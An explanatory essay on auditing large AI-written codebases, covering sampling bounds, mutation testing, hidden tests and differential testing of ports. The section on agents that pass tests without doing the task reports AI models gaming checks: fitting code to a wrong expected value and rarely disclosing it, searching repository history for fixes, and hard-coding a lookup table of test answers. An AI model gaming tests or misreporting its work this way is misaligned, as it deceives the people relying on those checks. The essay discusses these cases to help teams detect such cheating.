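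Readers raise false alarms too. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four open-source maintainers judge 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47. Whether to merge a pull request is a broader question than whether its code has a serious defect, but even a few false alarms would stop most releases under a zero-defect rule. A second person should confirm each reported defect, ideally by making the program fail.

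### Estimating what both readers missed

Comparing the defects found by two independent readers also gives an estimate of how many neither found. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch.

If reader A finds 20 defects in a piece of code and reader B finds 15, with 10 in common, then B found half of A's defects and seems to catch about half of all the defects. B's 15 should then be about half of the total, which makes the total about 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together they have found 25 different defects, so about five remain unseen. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes how inspectors have used such estimates to decide whether to stop or continue inspecting.

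The calculation allows A and B to differ in skill, but it assumes that B is no more likely to find a defect if A has found it. In practice some defects are much easier to find than others, and both readers find the easy ones. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the code contained another 30 defects that neither reader could recognise, A and B would report the same numbers and still conclude that five remained. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists models that let defects vary in difficulty, but two readers supply too little data to fit them well, and no model can count defects that nobody is able to see.

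*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* shows how large shared blind spots can be, at least among AI readers. One AI reading found 10.7% of the defective functions. If eight such readings had missed defects independently, together they would have found about 60%, but they found 30%. Twenty readings by models from three families found 48% and also flagged 36% of the correct functions. People probably differ more than repeated runs of one model do, but two engineers with the same training and the same specification will still miss some of the same defects, so the capture–recapture total is best treated as a minimum.

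### Rare and deliberate defects

If reviewers read a random sample of n functions from a program that has N, the chance that the sample includes one particular function is n/N. For 300 functions out of 50,000, that is 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of including it, reviewers would have to read 95% of the functions, or 47,500.

A random audit can only put an upper bound on how common serious defects are. If one function in the program can wipe the customer database, finding no serious defects in a random sample of 300 functions barely reduces the reviewer's uncertainty about that function, however the random numbers are chosen. To guard against a rare catastrophe or a back door, the team still has to read the sensitive code in full and restrict what the rest of the program can do.

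### Strata, risk and clusters

A team can focus some of its reading on dangerous code and still keep the bound by using stratified sampling. The team divides the functions into groups (strata) and draws at random from each.

Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 functions handle money, permissions or deletion, and the team can't read them all. A plain random sample of 300 would include about six of them. If those six were clean, the bound for the group would be 39%, which is too high to be useful. If the team instead reads 150 functions from the sensitive group and 150 from the rest, and all are clean, the bound is about 2% for each group, or at most about 20 sensitive functions and 980 others. This gives the team a weaker claim about the ordinary code but a much stronger one about the code that matters most. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

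Risk-weighted sampling gives each function its own chance of selection, based on how risky it looks. To estimate the overall defect rate, the team must weight each defect by the inverse of that chance. A defect in a function with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten, and one in a function with a 1% chance counts as a hundred. Every function needs some chance of selection for the estimate to cover the whole codebase.

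How much it helps to focus an audit on risky code depends on how well anyone can predict risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each change by its likelihood of causing a production incident. In the paper's example, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that group would be over 13 times as likely to cause an incident as a change outside it, but the other 40% of incident-causing changes would still be outside it. *Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014) gives an idea of the best case. In its simulation, inspecting only the items with the most defects per line found 578 defects, compared with 650 from inspecting everything. A real team could not choose items this way because it would not know where the defects were.

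Defects also cluster, as the Bun regressions did. The bound still holds if an agent has repeated one mistake in 500 functions, as long as the team draws individual functions at random, because the bound requires only that the draw be random. It fails if the team saves time by drawing whole files. If 1% of the files are bad throughout and the rest are clean, a sample of ten random files with 30 functions each also contains 300 functions, but all ten files will be clean about 90% of the time.

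Clustering also affects how reviewers should count defects. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a British edition of an international standard, advises inspectors to count an item only as good or bad if one cause may produce several faults in it. The same advice suits functions. When a function is bad because of a repeated mistake, searching for the pattern may let the team find and fix hundreds of defects in an afternoon. If the team knows which prompt or conversion rule produced each function, it can stratify the sample by prompt or rule and read at least one function from each stratum. A careful reader then has a chance to catch any rule that always goes wrong, including one that produced too few functions to show up in a plain sample.

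### Stopping early

Readers shouldn't need 15 hours to reject a bad program. In a sequential plan, they read one function at a time and check after each whether they have enough evidence to accept or reject the program. ISO (2006) recommends such plans for high-quality products because they need the smallest average sample of any plan with similar error rates.

Accendo Reliability, a blog for reliability engineers, gives an example of a sampling plan for telling a lot with 1% defective items from one with 5%. The inspector accepts the lot after 37 clean items or rejects it on a second failure within the first 29. The plan is quick, but it would accept a lot with 5% defective items about one time in five, which is too lax for this program.

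Under a stricter plan based on the same formulas, 0.1% defective (50 functions) is acceptable and 1% (500 functions) is unacceptable, with about a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the first or wrongly accepting the second. The team accepts the codebase after reading 326 functions with no defects. If it finds one defect, it must read 581 functions in total without finding a second before it can accept. A second defect within the first 185 functions stops the release. If 5% of the functions were defective, the second defect would typically appear after about 40 functions, or two hours of reading. As before, the plan is weaker if readers miss defects.

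The team has to set these limits in advance. If it reads 300 functions, dislikes the result and keeps reading until the result improves, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

### Published audits

Nobody appears to have published a random-sample audit of a large AI-written production codebase. This is surprising, given that a basic audit takes a few days.

The closest published example is *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which audited something much smaller than a codebase. It tested whether an AI system called Aristotle had correctly translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The researchers drew 60 statements at random from a benchmark, and human reviewers checked 59 translations because one output was missing. By majority vote, they judged 47 faithful to the original, so the error rate was about 20% (95% interval roughly 12% to 32%). This is a proper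 sampling audit, since it drew at random from a known list and had people judge each item, but formal statements from a benchmark are very different from a billing system.

Other studies have done parts of such an audit. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) drew a stratified sample of 717 agent-written pull requests, and two people coded each one for the reasons behind the decision, not for defects. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code scanner on all 1,210 merged agent-written pull requests in its dataset. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), itself AI-generated, counted all 13,365 blocks in the port marked "unsafe", where the Rust compiler leaves some memory-safety checks to the programmer. A complete count has no sampling error, but a scanner or text search finds only the patterns it was written to find, so it can't measure how many functions do the wrong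 thing.

### Sampling the code or the process

A team can also sample the output of the process that wrote the program, meaning the agents, prompts and checks it uses week after week. This supports a claim about what the process usually produces, including code it hasn't written yet, as long as the process stays the same. A sample of the code itself supports a claim only about that exact version, however it was produced. NIST makes a similar distinction between long-run quality control and one-off sampling of a lot. BSI's standard is primarily meant for samples from a process, but it can be used for a single isolated lot if the lot is large and the expected share of defective items is well below 10%, conditions the million-line program should meet.

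Meta does both kinds of vetting. Engineers approve scripts that make automatic edits by fixed rules once, instead of having an AI reviewer check every change. When a language model generates the edits, each change gets its own checks because the output varies. Changes made from one of Meta's standing prompts can skip human review only if that prompt has a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reversals, few human rejections and a minimum number of completed changes. The minimum matters because, by the rule of three, a prompt with 30 incident-free changes could still cause an incident one time in ten.

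Intercom, a customer-service software company, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that an AI system approved just over 100 pull requests in a pilot and developers reversed none of them. By the rule of three, the true reversal rate could still have been nearly 3%, and as at Microsoft, counting reversals misses most defects. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, reports that when people at the backup company Rewind reviewed the same changes as an AI reviewer, they agreed with its approvals about 99% of the time. This doesn't measure defects either, because the person and the AI can miss the same one. Rewind also has people read a sample of the AI reviewer's comments every quarter. Reading a random sample of the approved code against a written definition of a serious defect would let Rewind bound the rate of serious defects in that code.

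A record of past audits can tighten the bound on a new program. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such knowledge openly when a sample contains no events. Suppose earlier audits of the same agents' work covered 1,200 functions and found two defective ones. Pooling these with the 300 clean functions from the new program lowers the bound from 500 defective functions to about 210, or 0.4%. But this assumes that the old and new code have the same underlying defect rate. If the team has since switched models, rewritten its prompts or moved from small fixes to a full port, it should give the old audits little weight and state in the signed claim how much they contributed.

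## Checking that the tests would notice a fault

A team that plants defects to see how many its readers find can also count how many its tests catch. Suppose the million-line program comes with 60,000 tests and all of them pass. This result means little until the team knows how many of the tests would have failed if the program were wrong. A test that runs a function without checking the answer, for example, will pass unless the program crashes.

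Checking the tests matters more when one model wrote both the code and the tests. The model can build the same misreading into both. It can also run the new code and copy its output into the test as the expected value, a shortcut human testers know well. Such a test can detect a later change in behaviour, but it can't show that the original behaviour was right.

### Whether the tests run and what they compare

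Most testing tools report overall success even when an author has marked some tests as skipped. The team should therefore count the tests in the repository, count those that ran on the release version, and explain any difference. It should also compare both numbers with last week's, in case an agent deleted a test it couldn't pass.

Reviewers can next check the assertions, the lines that compare the program's output with the expected answer. A script can find tests that have no assertion, or that only check that some answer came back. A person can then read a random 100 of the remaining tests, asking where each expected value came from and what mistake would make the test fail. If all 100 are sound, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the remaining tests are weak.

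Reviewers can also search the program itself for code written to suit the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the signs, such as branches that depend on a test's sample inputs, expected text or file names.

### Breaking the program on purpose

In a guide to moving large programs to a new language, Anthropic (2026) recommends checking the tests used to determine when the job is finished. The tests should be run on the original program, where they should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, where they should fail. If agents rewrite old tests to run on both the original and the new program, Anthropic recommends having other agents check that the new assertions are no weaker.

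A team with a brand-new program has no original to run, but it can still test its suite by adding faults on purpose. In an afternoon, someone could remove a permission check, make the program send each payment twice, and run the suite after each change. If every test still passes after a change, the team should write better tests for that code before measuring anything else. A few hand-picked faults can only show that the suite can catch a fault, not how often it would.

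### Why full coverage can miss a wrong boundary

Coverage is the share of the program that runs during the tests, usually counted in lines. Suppose a shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more and charges $5 on smaller ones. An agent writes this function:

```
function shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The agent also writes two tests, one checking that an $80 order ships free and the other that a $20 order is charged $5 for shipping. Both pass, and together they run every line, so coverage is 100%. But a customer who spends exactly $50 pays for shipping, because the agent wrote "more than 50" where the shop promised "50 or more".

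High coverage is also a poor guide to how many faults a suite catches. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) tested 31,000 suites, each drawn at random from the existing tests of one of five Java programs, and counted how many planted faults each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage generally caught more, but mainly because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. For one date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 across suites of all sizes to about zero among suites of the same size. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count branches or combinations of conditions, predicted the number of faults caught little better than line coverage did.

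The type of test matters too. According to Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, tests of small pieces of code usually notice a fault in the code they run. Tests of a whole application vary much more, and the worst suite in the study had only a 28.5% chance of noticing one. Teamscale has a commercial interest because it sells tools for analysing tests, but the result makes sense, because one test of a whole application can run thousands of functions and check a single number at the end.

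Low coverage is still a useful warning, because tests can't find a wrong answer in code they never run.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing automates the deliberate breakage. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as replacing "more than" with "less than", and runs the tests. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the suite detects it if at least one test fails. The table shows four mutants of the shipping function.

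| Change to the function | $80 order (should be free) | $20 order (should cost $5) | Noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | $5 | free | Yes |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | $1 | $5 | Yes |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | free | $6 | Yes |
| `>` becomes `>=` | free | $5 | No |

The mutation score is

faults noticed / (faults planted − equivalent faults),

which here is 3/4, or 75%. An equivalent fault is a change that makes no difference to what the program does, so no test could notice it. *Lecture 2*, from a university course on software testing, gives an example. In a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, changing `<` to `<=` only matters when the numbers are equal, and then either one is the right answer.

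The unnoticed mutant shows that no test covers an order of exactly $50. If someone writes one based on the shop's promise, it will check for free shipping, fail, and expose the bug. But if a model writes it by copying the program's output, it will check for a $5 charge. The suite will then detect all four mutants and score 100%, but the bug will remain, and the new test will fail when someone fixes it. So a team needs to know where the expected values came from before it can trust even a perfect score.

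Testing every possible mutant of a million lines would take far too much computing, but a random sample is enough to estimate the score. Suppose the team picks 1,000 lines that a tool can alter and plants one fault in each. The tests detect 782, and reviewers find that 80 of the other 218 are equivalent. Excluding those 80, the score is 782/920, or 85%, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 87%. If each mutant takes five minutes to build and test, the run takes 83 hours of machine time, which the team can spread over many machines. Examining the 218 survivors may take longer, but the team can skip that step by counting them all as misses and reporting a more pessimistic score of 78%.

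Google's experience supports planting only one fault per line. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues found that on more than 90% of lines, the tests caught either all the planted faults or none. Reviewing the faults that tests miss can still waste a lot of time. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that Google's developers at first considered 85% of the planted faults they saw unproductive, often because a test for them would have been useless or even harmful. Google now avoids planting faults in code such as logging statements.

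### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

The best evidence comes from *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* by Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), who studied 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and 480 tests that exposed those faults. Of these tests, 258 ran no lines that the existing suite had missed, so a coverage report would not have shown that they were needed. But 153 of the 258 raised the mutation score. Among automatically generated suites, the mutation score also tracked the detection of real faults better than line coverage did.

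For 73% of the real faults, a test that exposed the fault also caught at least one mutant that the old suite had missed. Better mutation tools could have covered perhaps another 10%. No obvious small change to the code would imitate the other 17% or so, mostly because the developer had chosen the wrong algorithm.

Petrović's team got a similar result from 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For 70% of them, mutation testing would have flagged a gap in the tests when the developer introduced the bug, even though the tests already ran the affected code. The team notes that the method can help check that an algorithm works as written, but not that it is the right one.

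People wrote the faults in both studies. It seems plausible that agents make fewer slips than people but misunderstand more requirements. If so, mutants will resemble agents' mistakes less closely than these figures suggest.

### Mutants and tests written by AI

Language models can plant faults that resemble the mistakes a team worries about. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a plain-language description of a concern, such as a past privacy bug. The system prompts a model to write a similar fault that the existing tests miss, then prompts it to write a test that catches the fault. Late in 2024, Meta ran the system on 10,795 classes (units of code that group related functions) and got 571 new tests. Nearly half of them, 277, ran only lines that existing tests already ran, so a tool that aimed only for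 coverage would have discarded them. In trials on Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

The system also used a model to identify equivalent mutants. The model alone found only 47% of them, but after a simple program removed the obvious cases, the combined process found 96%. This could save much of the time people spend examining surviving mutants.

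Meta's system keeps only tests that pass on the current code, so they can catch future regressions but not bugs that are already there. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find bugs in new changes. A model infers what a risky change is supposed to do, lists ways it could go wrong and writes tests for those mistakes. The team keeps the tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Most of these failures come from intended changes in behaviour, so Meta filters them before asking engineers about any. After 41 enquiries, it had found eight real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. This seems worthwhile, since engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. But the method needs an older version to compare with, so it can't be used on a new program.

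### Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A mutation score measures how well the tests catch small random faults. It doesn't account for an agent that has written its code to fit the tests.

One way to measure this is to give agents a task whose tests contain a mistake. In the problems in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), one expected value is wrong, so every correct solution fails a test. An honest agent can accept the failure or report the faulty test. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts at similar tasks. It changed its solution to produce the wrong answer the test expected, but never edited the test file, which the instructions forbade. A team that only checked whether agents had altered its tests would have missed this cheating. Across three models, only 27% of the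 cheating attempts ended with a clear explanation of the conflict to the user. Teams could plant a wrong expected value in their own tests to see whether their agents report it.

More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) gave nine agents chances to cheat at ten kinds of work. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In the software tasks, cheating meant looking for the existing fix in the repository's history, and rates ranged from zero to 68%. GPT-6 Sol never did this, yet its overall rate was 72%, so good behaviour on one kind of task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another. Reminders to work honestly usually reduced cheating but did not end it.

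The most relevant measurement for large programs is *SpecBench* (2026), in which Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to build 30 systems, the largest equivalent to about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features in ways the specification already required. The researchers tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models, and nearly all did very well on the visible tests. The difference between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the system. Near the top of the range, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

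One agent, asked for a compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the right answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. But Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the parts worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't use columns that came from joining two tables. The person signing should probably worry most about this kind of failure, which can happen without any intent to deceive.

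Human reviewers also reject many changes that pass their tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject good human work. Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. No similar comparison seems to exist for the models of 2026. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, suggests that weak tests persist. It examined a harder benchmark, on which the best score had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. Engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, while an AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

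### Hidden tests and general rules

The best defence is to keep some tests hidden from the agents that write the code. Someone else, or at least a different model, should write these held-out tests from the specification without seeing the program. Many of them should combine features, since the agents in SpecBench failed on tests of that kind. The team should store them where the agents can't reach them, which rules out the project's repository and its history.

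Reviewers should track the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. If the program passes 100% of the visible tests and 92% of the hidden ones, the visible result overstates how well it works by at least eight points on the kinds of use that the hidden tests cover. Once the team shows an agent a failing hidden test, the team has to write a new hidden test to replace it. Giving agents more tests to work from is a less reliable way to narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

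Property-based tests can also check inputs beyond the examples an agent has seen. The author states a rule that should hold for a range of inputs, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. For the shop, the rule could be "every order of $50 or more ships free". A tool that tries an order of exactly $50 would find the bug. Some rules need no expected values, such as "saving a record and loading it again returns the same record".

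In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues had language models write such rules for short programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that had passed their ordinary tests broke a rule. On one of the two benchmarks, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed held-out tests broke a rule, which is a good reason to use both rules and tests. A model can get a rule wrong, so a person should check each failure against the specification.

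Some developers barely read the code if the tests are strong enough. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a parser, a program that works out the structure of typed computer commands. Agents wrote it, and Stannard rarely reviews the code. Stannard tests it in under a minute on thousands of commands with known correct results, many taken from real use. Regressions still occur, and each becomes a new test. But the parser does one narrow job whose answers are easy to check. Stannard advises reading most AI-written code and says applications with user data and passwords are much harder to verify this way.

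### What a strong suite lets a reviewer sign

Even an excellent mutation score doesn't measure the remaining risk. If the agents made D mistakes of the kind that mutants imitate and fixed the 85% that the tests detected, 0.15 × D would remain. That is 150 defects if D was 1,000 and 1,500 if it was 10,000, but nobody knows D. The score also leaves out wrong algorithms and misunderstood requirements. The held-out tests can reveal some of those, but their pass rate doesn't put a bound on the remaining risk either, unless the team draws the tests at random from real use.

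A reviewer whose suite has passed all these checks can sign this statement: "The version we are releasing passed all 60,000 of its own tests, with none skipped, and all 500 tests that the authoring agents never saw. Its own tests detected 85% of the 920 behaviour-changing faults we planted at random."

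## Comparing the new program with the old one

When a new program replaces an old one that people trust, the old program can supply the expected values for tests. In differential testing, the team runs both programs on the same inputs and investigates every difference in behaviour.

McKeeman used the method to test C compilers, which turn C code into machine instructions, at the computer maker DIGITAL, and described it in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). It is hard to work out by hand what a long random C program should print, but a machine can put the program through several compilers and compare the results. McKeeman also suggested using the method to replace old software without upsetting its users, as most AI ports try to do.

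### How to run the comparison

The team comparing the programs first collects inputs, ideally a mix of real and generated requests. McKeeman's team found that random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so they generated valid programs and then changed a few words or characters to test the error handling. Inputs also include settings. When McKeeman's team first tested randomly generated settings, they found that one compiler couldn't compile its own files.

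Both programs must then run under identical conditions, with the same copy of the database, clock time and random seed, and with recorded replies in place of outside services such as a bank. Comparing two runs of the old program first is useful, because any difference between them comes from the setup.

Some remaining differences will be legitimate. For example, the two programs may number new records differently, or return a list in a different order when the order doesn't matter. A script removes these differences before the comparison, which is called normalising. McKeeman's team printed only a few digits of each decimal number so that rounding errors wouldn't register as differences. But each rule can hide a bug. If the script sorts every list, the comparison won't show when the new program fails to sort a list that the old one sorted. The rules should be few and narrow, and whoever signs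 should read them.

The script should compare side effects, including database changes, files, emails and payments, as well as replies. Otherwise, a new program that replies "saved" without saving anything would pass.

Finally, people sort the differences.

| Kind of difference | Example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| New bug | The new program ignores a customer's second discount | Fixes the new program |
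| Old bug | The old program charges twice on 29 February | Decides whether to keep the behaviour for now |
| Intended change | New invoices show a tax number | Records who asked for the change |

If 0.5% of a million requests differ, the team has 5,000 differences to explain, though these may have only a few dozen causes. McKeeman noted that random testing keeps finding the same bug until someone fixes it. DIGITAL's system shortened each failing test automatically by deleting a piece, rerunning the test and keeping the deletion if the problem remained. It typically reduced a program of 500 or 600 lines to a few lines, often after more than 10,000 compilations. The agent that wrote the port can do this work, but a person should approve every "intended change", since a bug given that label also disappears from the list.

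### A translation that differs by one cent

Suppose a shop is moving its billing program from Python to TypeScript and runs a half-price sale. Prices are in whole cents, and an agent translates the line that halves them:

```
Python:      half = round(price / 2)
TypeScript:  half = Math.round(price / 2)
```

The two lines round exact halves differently, though they look equivalent. Python rounds them to the nearest even number, while TypeScript always rounds them up, which for a negative number means towards zero.

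| Price in cents | Exact half | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 999 | 499.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 449 | 224.5 | 224 | 225 |
| −999 (a refund) | −499.5 | −500 | −499 |

A sale at any price ending in .00, .50, .95 or .99 gives the same result in both languages. If all the shop's prices have these endings, it could replay millions of past sales without finding a difference, but the first refund of a $9.99 item would come out a cent short.

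An odd price such as $4.49 would expose the problem, as would a refund of an odd price such as $9.99. Random whole-cent prices would also work, because a quarter of them give different answers in the two programs. Twenty random prices would all miss the problem only about 0.3% of the time. More generally, the team should add inputs where the two languages disagree, such as halves, negative numbers, empty lists and very large values. Anthropic recommends making an inventory of the differences between the languages when preparing a port, and the team can also use it to choose test inputs.

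### Recorded traffic and shadow runs

Recorded requests show how customers use the program, including odd habits that testers are unlikely to think of. They also contain personal data, so the team has to clean them before use, as Stannard did with the commands collected to test the parser described earlier. Cleaning can remove a detail that would have caused a failure, such as an unusual character in a name.

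In a shadow run, the new program receives a copy of each live request while the old one continues to serve customers. The team compares the two replies and discards the new program's reply. The new program must not charge cards or send emails during the run, so it needs its own database and dummy versions of the outside services. If it stores one balance incorrectly, every later request about that customer may differ too, so the team has to keep resetting the new program's data from the old system. Shadow runs are therefore easiest for requests that only look something up. Unlike recordings, they test the new program on today's requests at today's volume.

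Either method can support a number if the team draws its requests at random from real use. By the rule of three, a million requests with no unexplained difference give 95% confidence that the programs disagree on at most about three requests per million. The new program can be wrong only where the old one is also wrong or where the two differ, so

failure rate of new program ≤ failure rate of old program + rate of disagreement.

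If the old program fails on 20 requests per million, the new one fails on at most about 23. But teams usually estimate the old program's failure rate from complaints, which undercount failures. The bound also applies only to requests like those the team sampled. A sample from March gives little evidence about the annual accounts that customers close in December.

After agents have fixed the differences, the team should repeat the comparison on requests the agents haven't seen. The team could then sign this statement: "On one million requests drawn at random from March's traffic, both programs gave the same replies and made the same database changes, apart from the 41 intended changes listed here."

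### The record on compilers

The strongest evidence for differential testing still comes from compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and used it for three years. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs a priority high enough to block a release. Every compiler both crashed and silently produced wrong machine code when given valid programs.

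Much of the work on Csmith went into avoiding false alarms. The C standard lists 191 kinds of mistake after which a program may do anything, and 52 situations in which compilers may choose between several behaviours. Csmith had to generate programs whose output depended on none of these, because otherwise two correct compilers could have produced programs with different output. A team porting a business program faces the same problem wherever nobody has decided what the program should do.

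With three or more compilers, Yang and colleagues could presume the majority was right. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. A team with only an old program and a new one has no majority to rely on, so when their outputs differ, a person has to work out which is wrong.

Adding Csmith's programs to the compilers' existing tests hardly increased coverage, so most of the bugs were probably in code that those tests already ran. The random programs combined features in ways the fixed tests didn't.

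CompCert is a compiler whose developers have proved large parts of it correct by machine. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its unproved front end that silently produced wrong code. They also found two cases in which CompCert produced an instruction containing too large a number, because the formal description of the processor omitted a size limit. But they found none of the middle-stage errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code.

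Bugs can remain after a comparison stops finding them. After Csmith had apparently run out of bugs to find in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) attribute this to biases in Csmith that left it unable to exercise parts of the compilers.

AI has made these comparisons easier to set up. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, a programmer describes using OpenAI's Codex agent in January 2026 to write a generator. It produced random programs and checked that each did the same thing before and after part of LLVM processed it. The programmer found and fixed five bugs within a few weeks.

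### Two ports by AI agents

Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, used Claude to port an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The tool had no test suite that could run on both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on each version and compared the results. Agents fixed the differences until all seven passed. A final check compared the output of every command with the original's output.

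Seven scenarios is about one for every 24,000 lines. Claude then designed its own tests of the whole program, ran them overnight and fixed what broke, four nights in a row. Anthropic says this caught small annoyances that no list of scenarios would have included, but gives no count. The case shows that a port can have a good oracle even without usable tests. Comparing every command is much better than comparing seven scenarios, though a command can work correctly with one set of options and fail with another.

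*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a stricter check, used in porting the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird web browser. Kling, Ladybird's founder, directed Claude Code and Codex through hundreds of small prompts. In about two weeks, they translated the C++ code that turns JavaScript into simple internal instructions, producing about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling required both versions to produce identical instructions, byte for byte. This is stricter than requiring web pages to behave the same, because it can reveal a difference before it affects any page. To pass, the new code had to imitate how the old code worked internally, and Kling accepted clumsy Rust as a result.

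The new version caused no regressions in 52,898 standard JavaScript tests or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling also browsed the web while both versions ran side by side and their output was compared, which was in effect a shadow run with one user.

Within a week of the announcement, Kling had fixed several problems that this checking had missed:

- The comparison of instructions covered only the top level of each script. The engine compiles the body of a function later, when the page first needs it, and nothing compared those instructions. Kling extended the comparison to include them.
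- On nested brackets, the new parser's work could double with each level. The old parser avoided this by remembering failed attempts, which the translation had left out. The output was the same, so only a timing test could have revealed it.
- The engine crashed on one valid but unusual combination of features, a text pattern inside the initial value of a class field.
- The new code sometimes failed to stop the engine's memory cleaner from running at a dangerous moment, so the cleaner could remove data still in use and cause a crash later.

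These are few problems for 25,000 lines, and the comparison was unusually thorough. But a reviewer who certified that all the instructions were identical would have been vouching for something nobody had checked. The remedy is to test the comparison by planting a difference in each part of the new program and confirming that the comparison reports it.

Ladybird (2026) let users switch back to the C++ version at first. In March, Ladybird deleted the old code, about 20,000 lines, which ended the comparison between the two versions. This was reasonable because keeping both in step takes work, but a team should first save a working copy of the old program and a large set of its outputs. Someone may later need to check whether a strange behaviour is new.

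### A new compiler with GCC as the reference

An existing program can sometimes serve as the oracle for a new one, meaning the reference its output is checked against. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same bug, because the kernel was a single test that either passed or failed.

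Carlini's solution was to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it failed, an agent could move some of them back to GCC and try again until it found the file that caused the failure. Each agent could then work on a different bug. The method missed pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, which took a further search to find. A kernel with 2,844 files has about four million pairs, too many to test one by one.

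The finished compiler built a Linux kernel that could start up, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Outsiders soon found more problems. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, reports that the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from a newer generator. These programs are stranger than most real code, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures, but the miscompilations would have been hard to predict from the 99% pass rate.

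Other faults can't be found by compiling working programs. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones found that the new compiler handled correct C well but was very poor at detecting mistakes in incorrect C. To catch that, the team would have had to give both compilers faulty programs and compare the error reports. Jones also found that one optimisation had been coded but did nothing. In *CCC vs GCC*, a database test took 10.3 seconds when GCC had compiled the database without optimisation, and over two hours when the new compiler had compiled it. The new compiler also needed nearly six times as much memory as GCC to compile code. Modular, a software company, concluded from several of the design choices that the agents had aimed more at passing tests than at building something general.

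### What identical output can hide

A port tested only against the old program will preserve the old program's bugs, and may need extra code to do so. Keeping those bugs is often the right choice for the first release, since customers may depend on the old behaviour and every correction makes the comparison harder to interpret. But reviewers should certify only that the new program behaves like the old one, not that it is correct, because both programs may be wrong in the same way.

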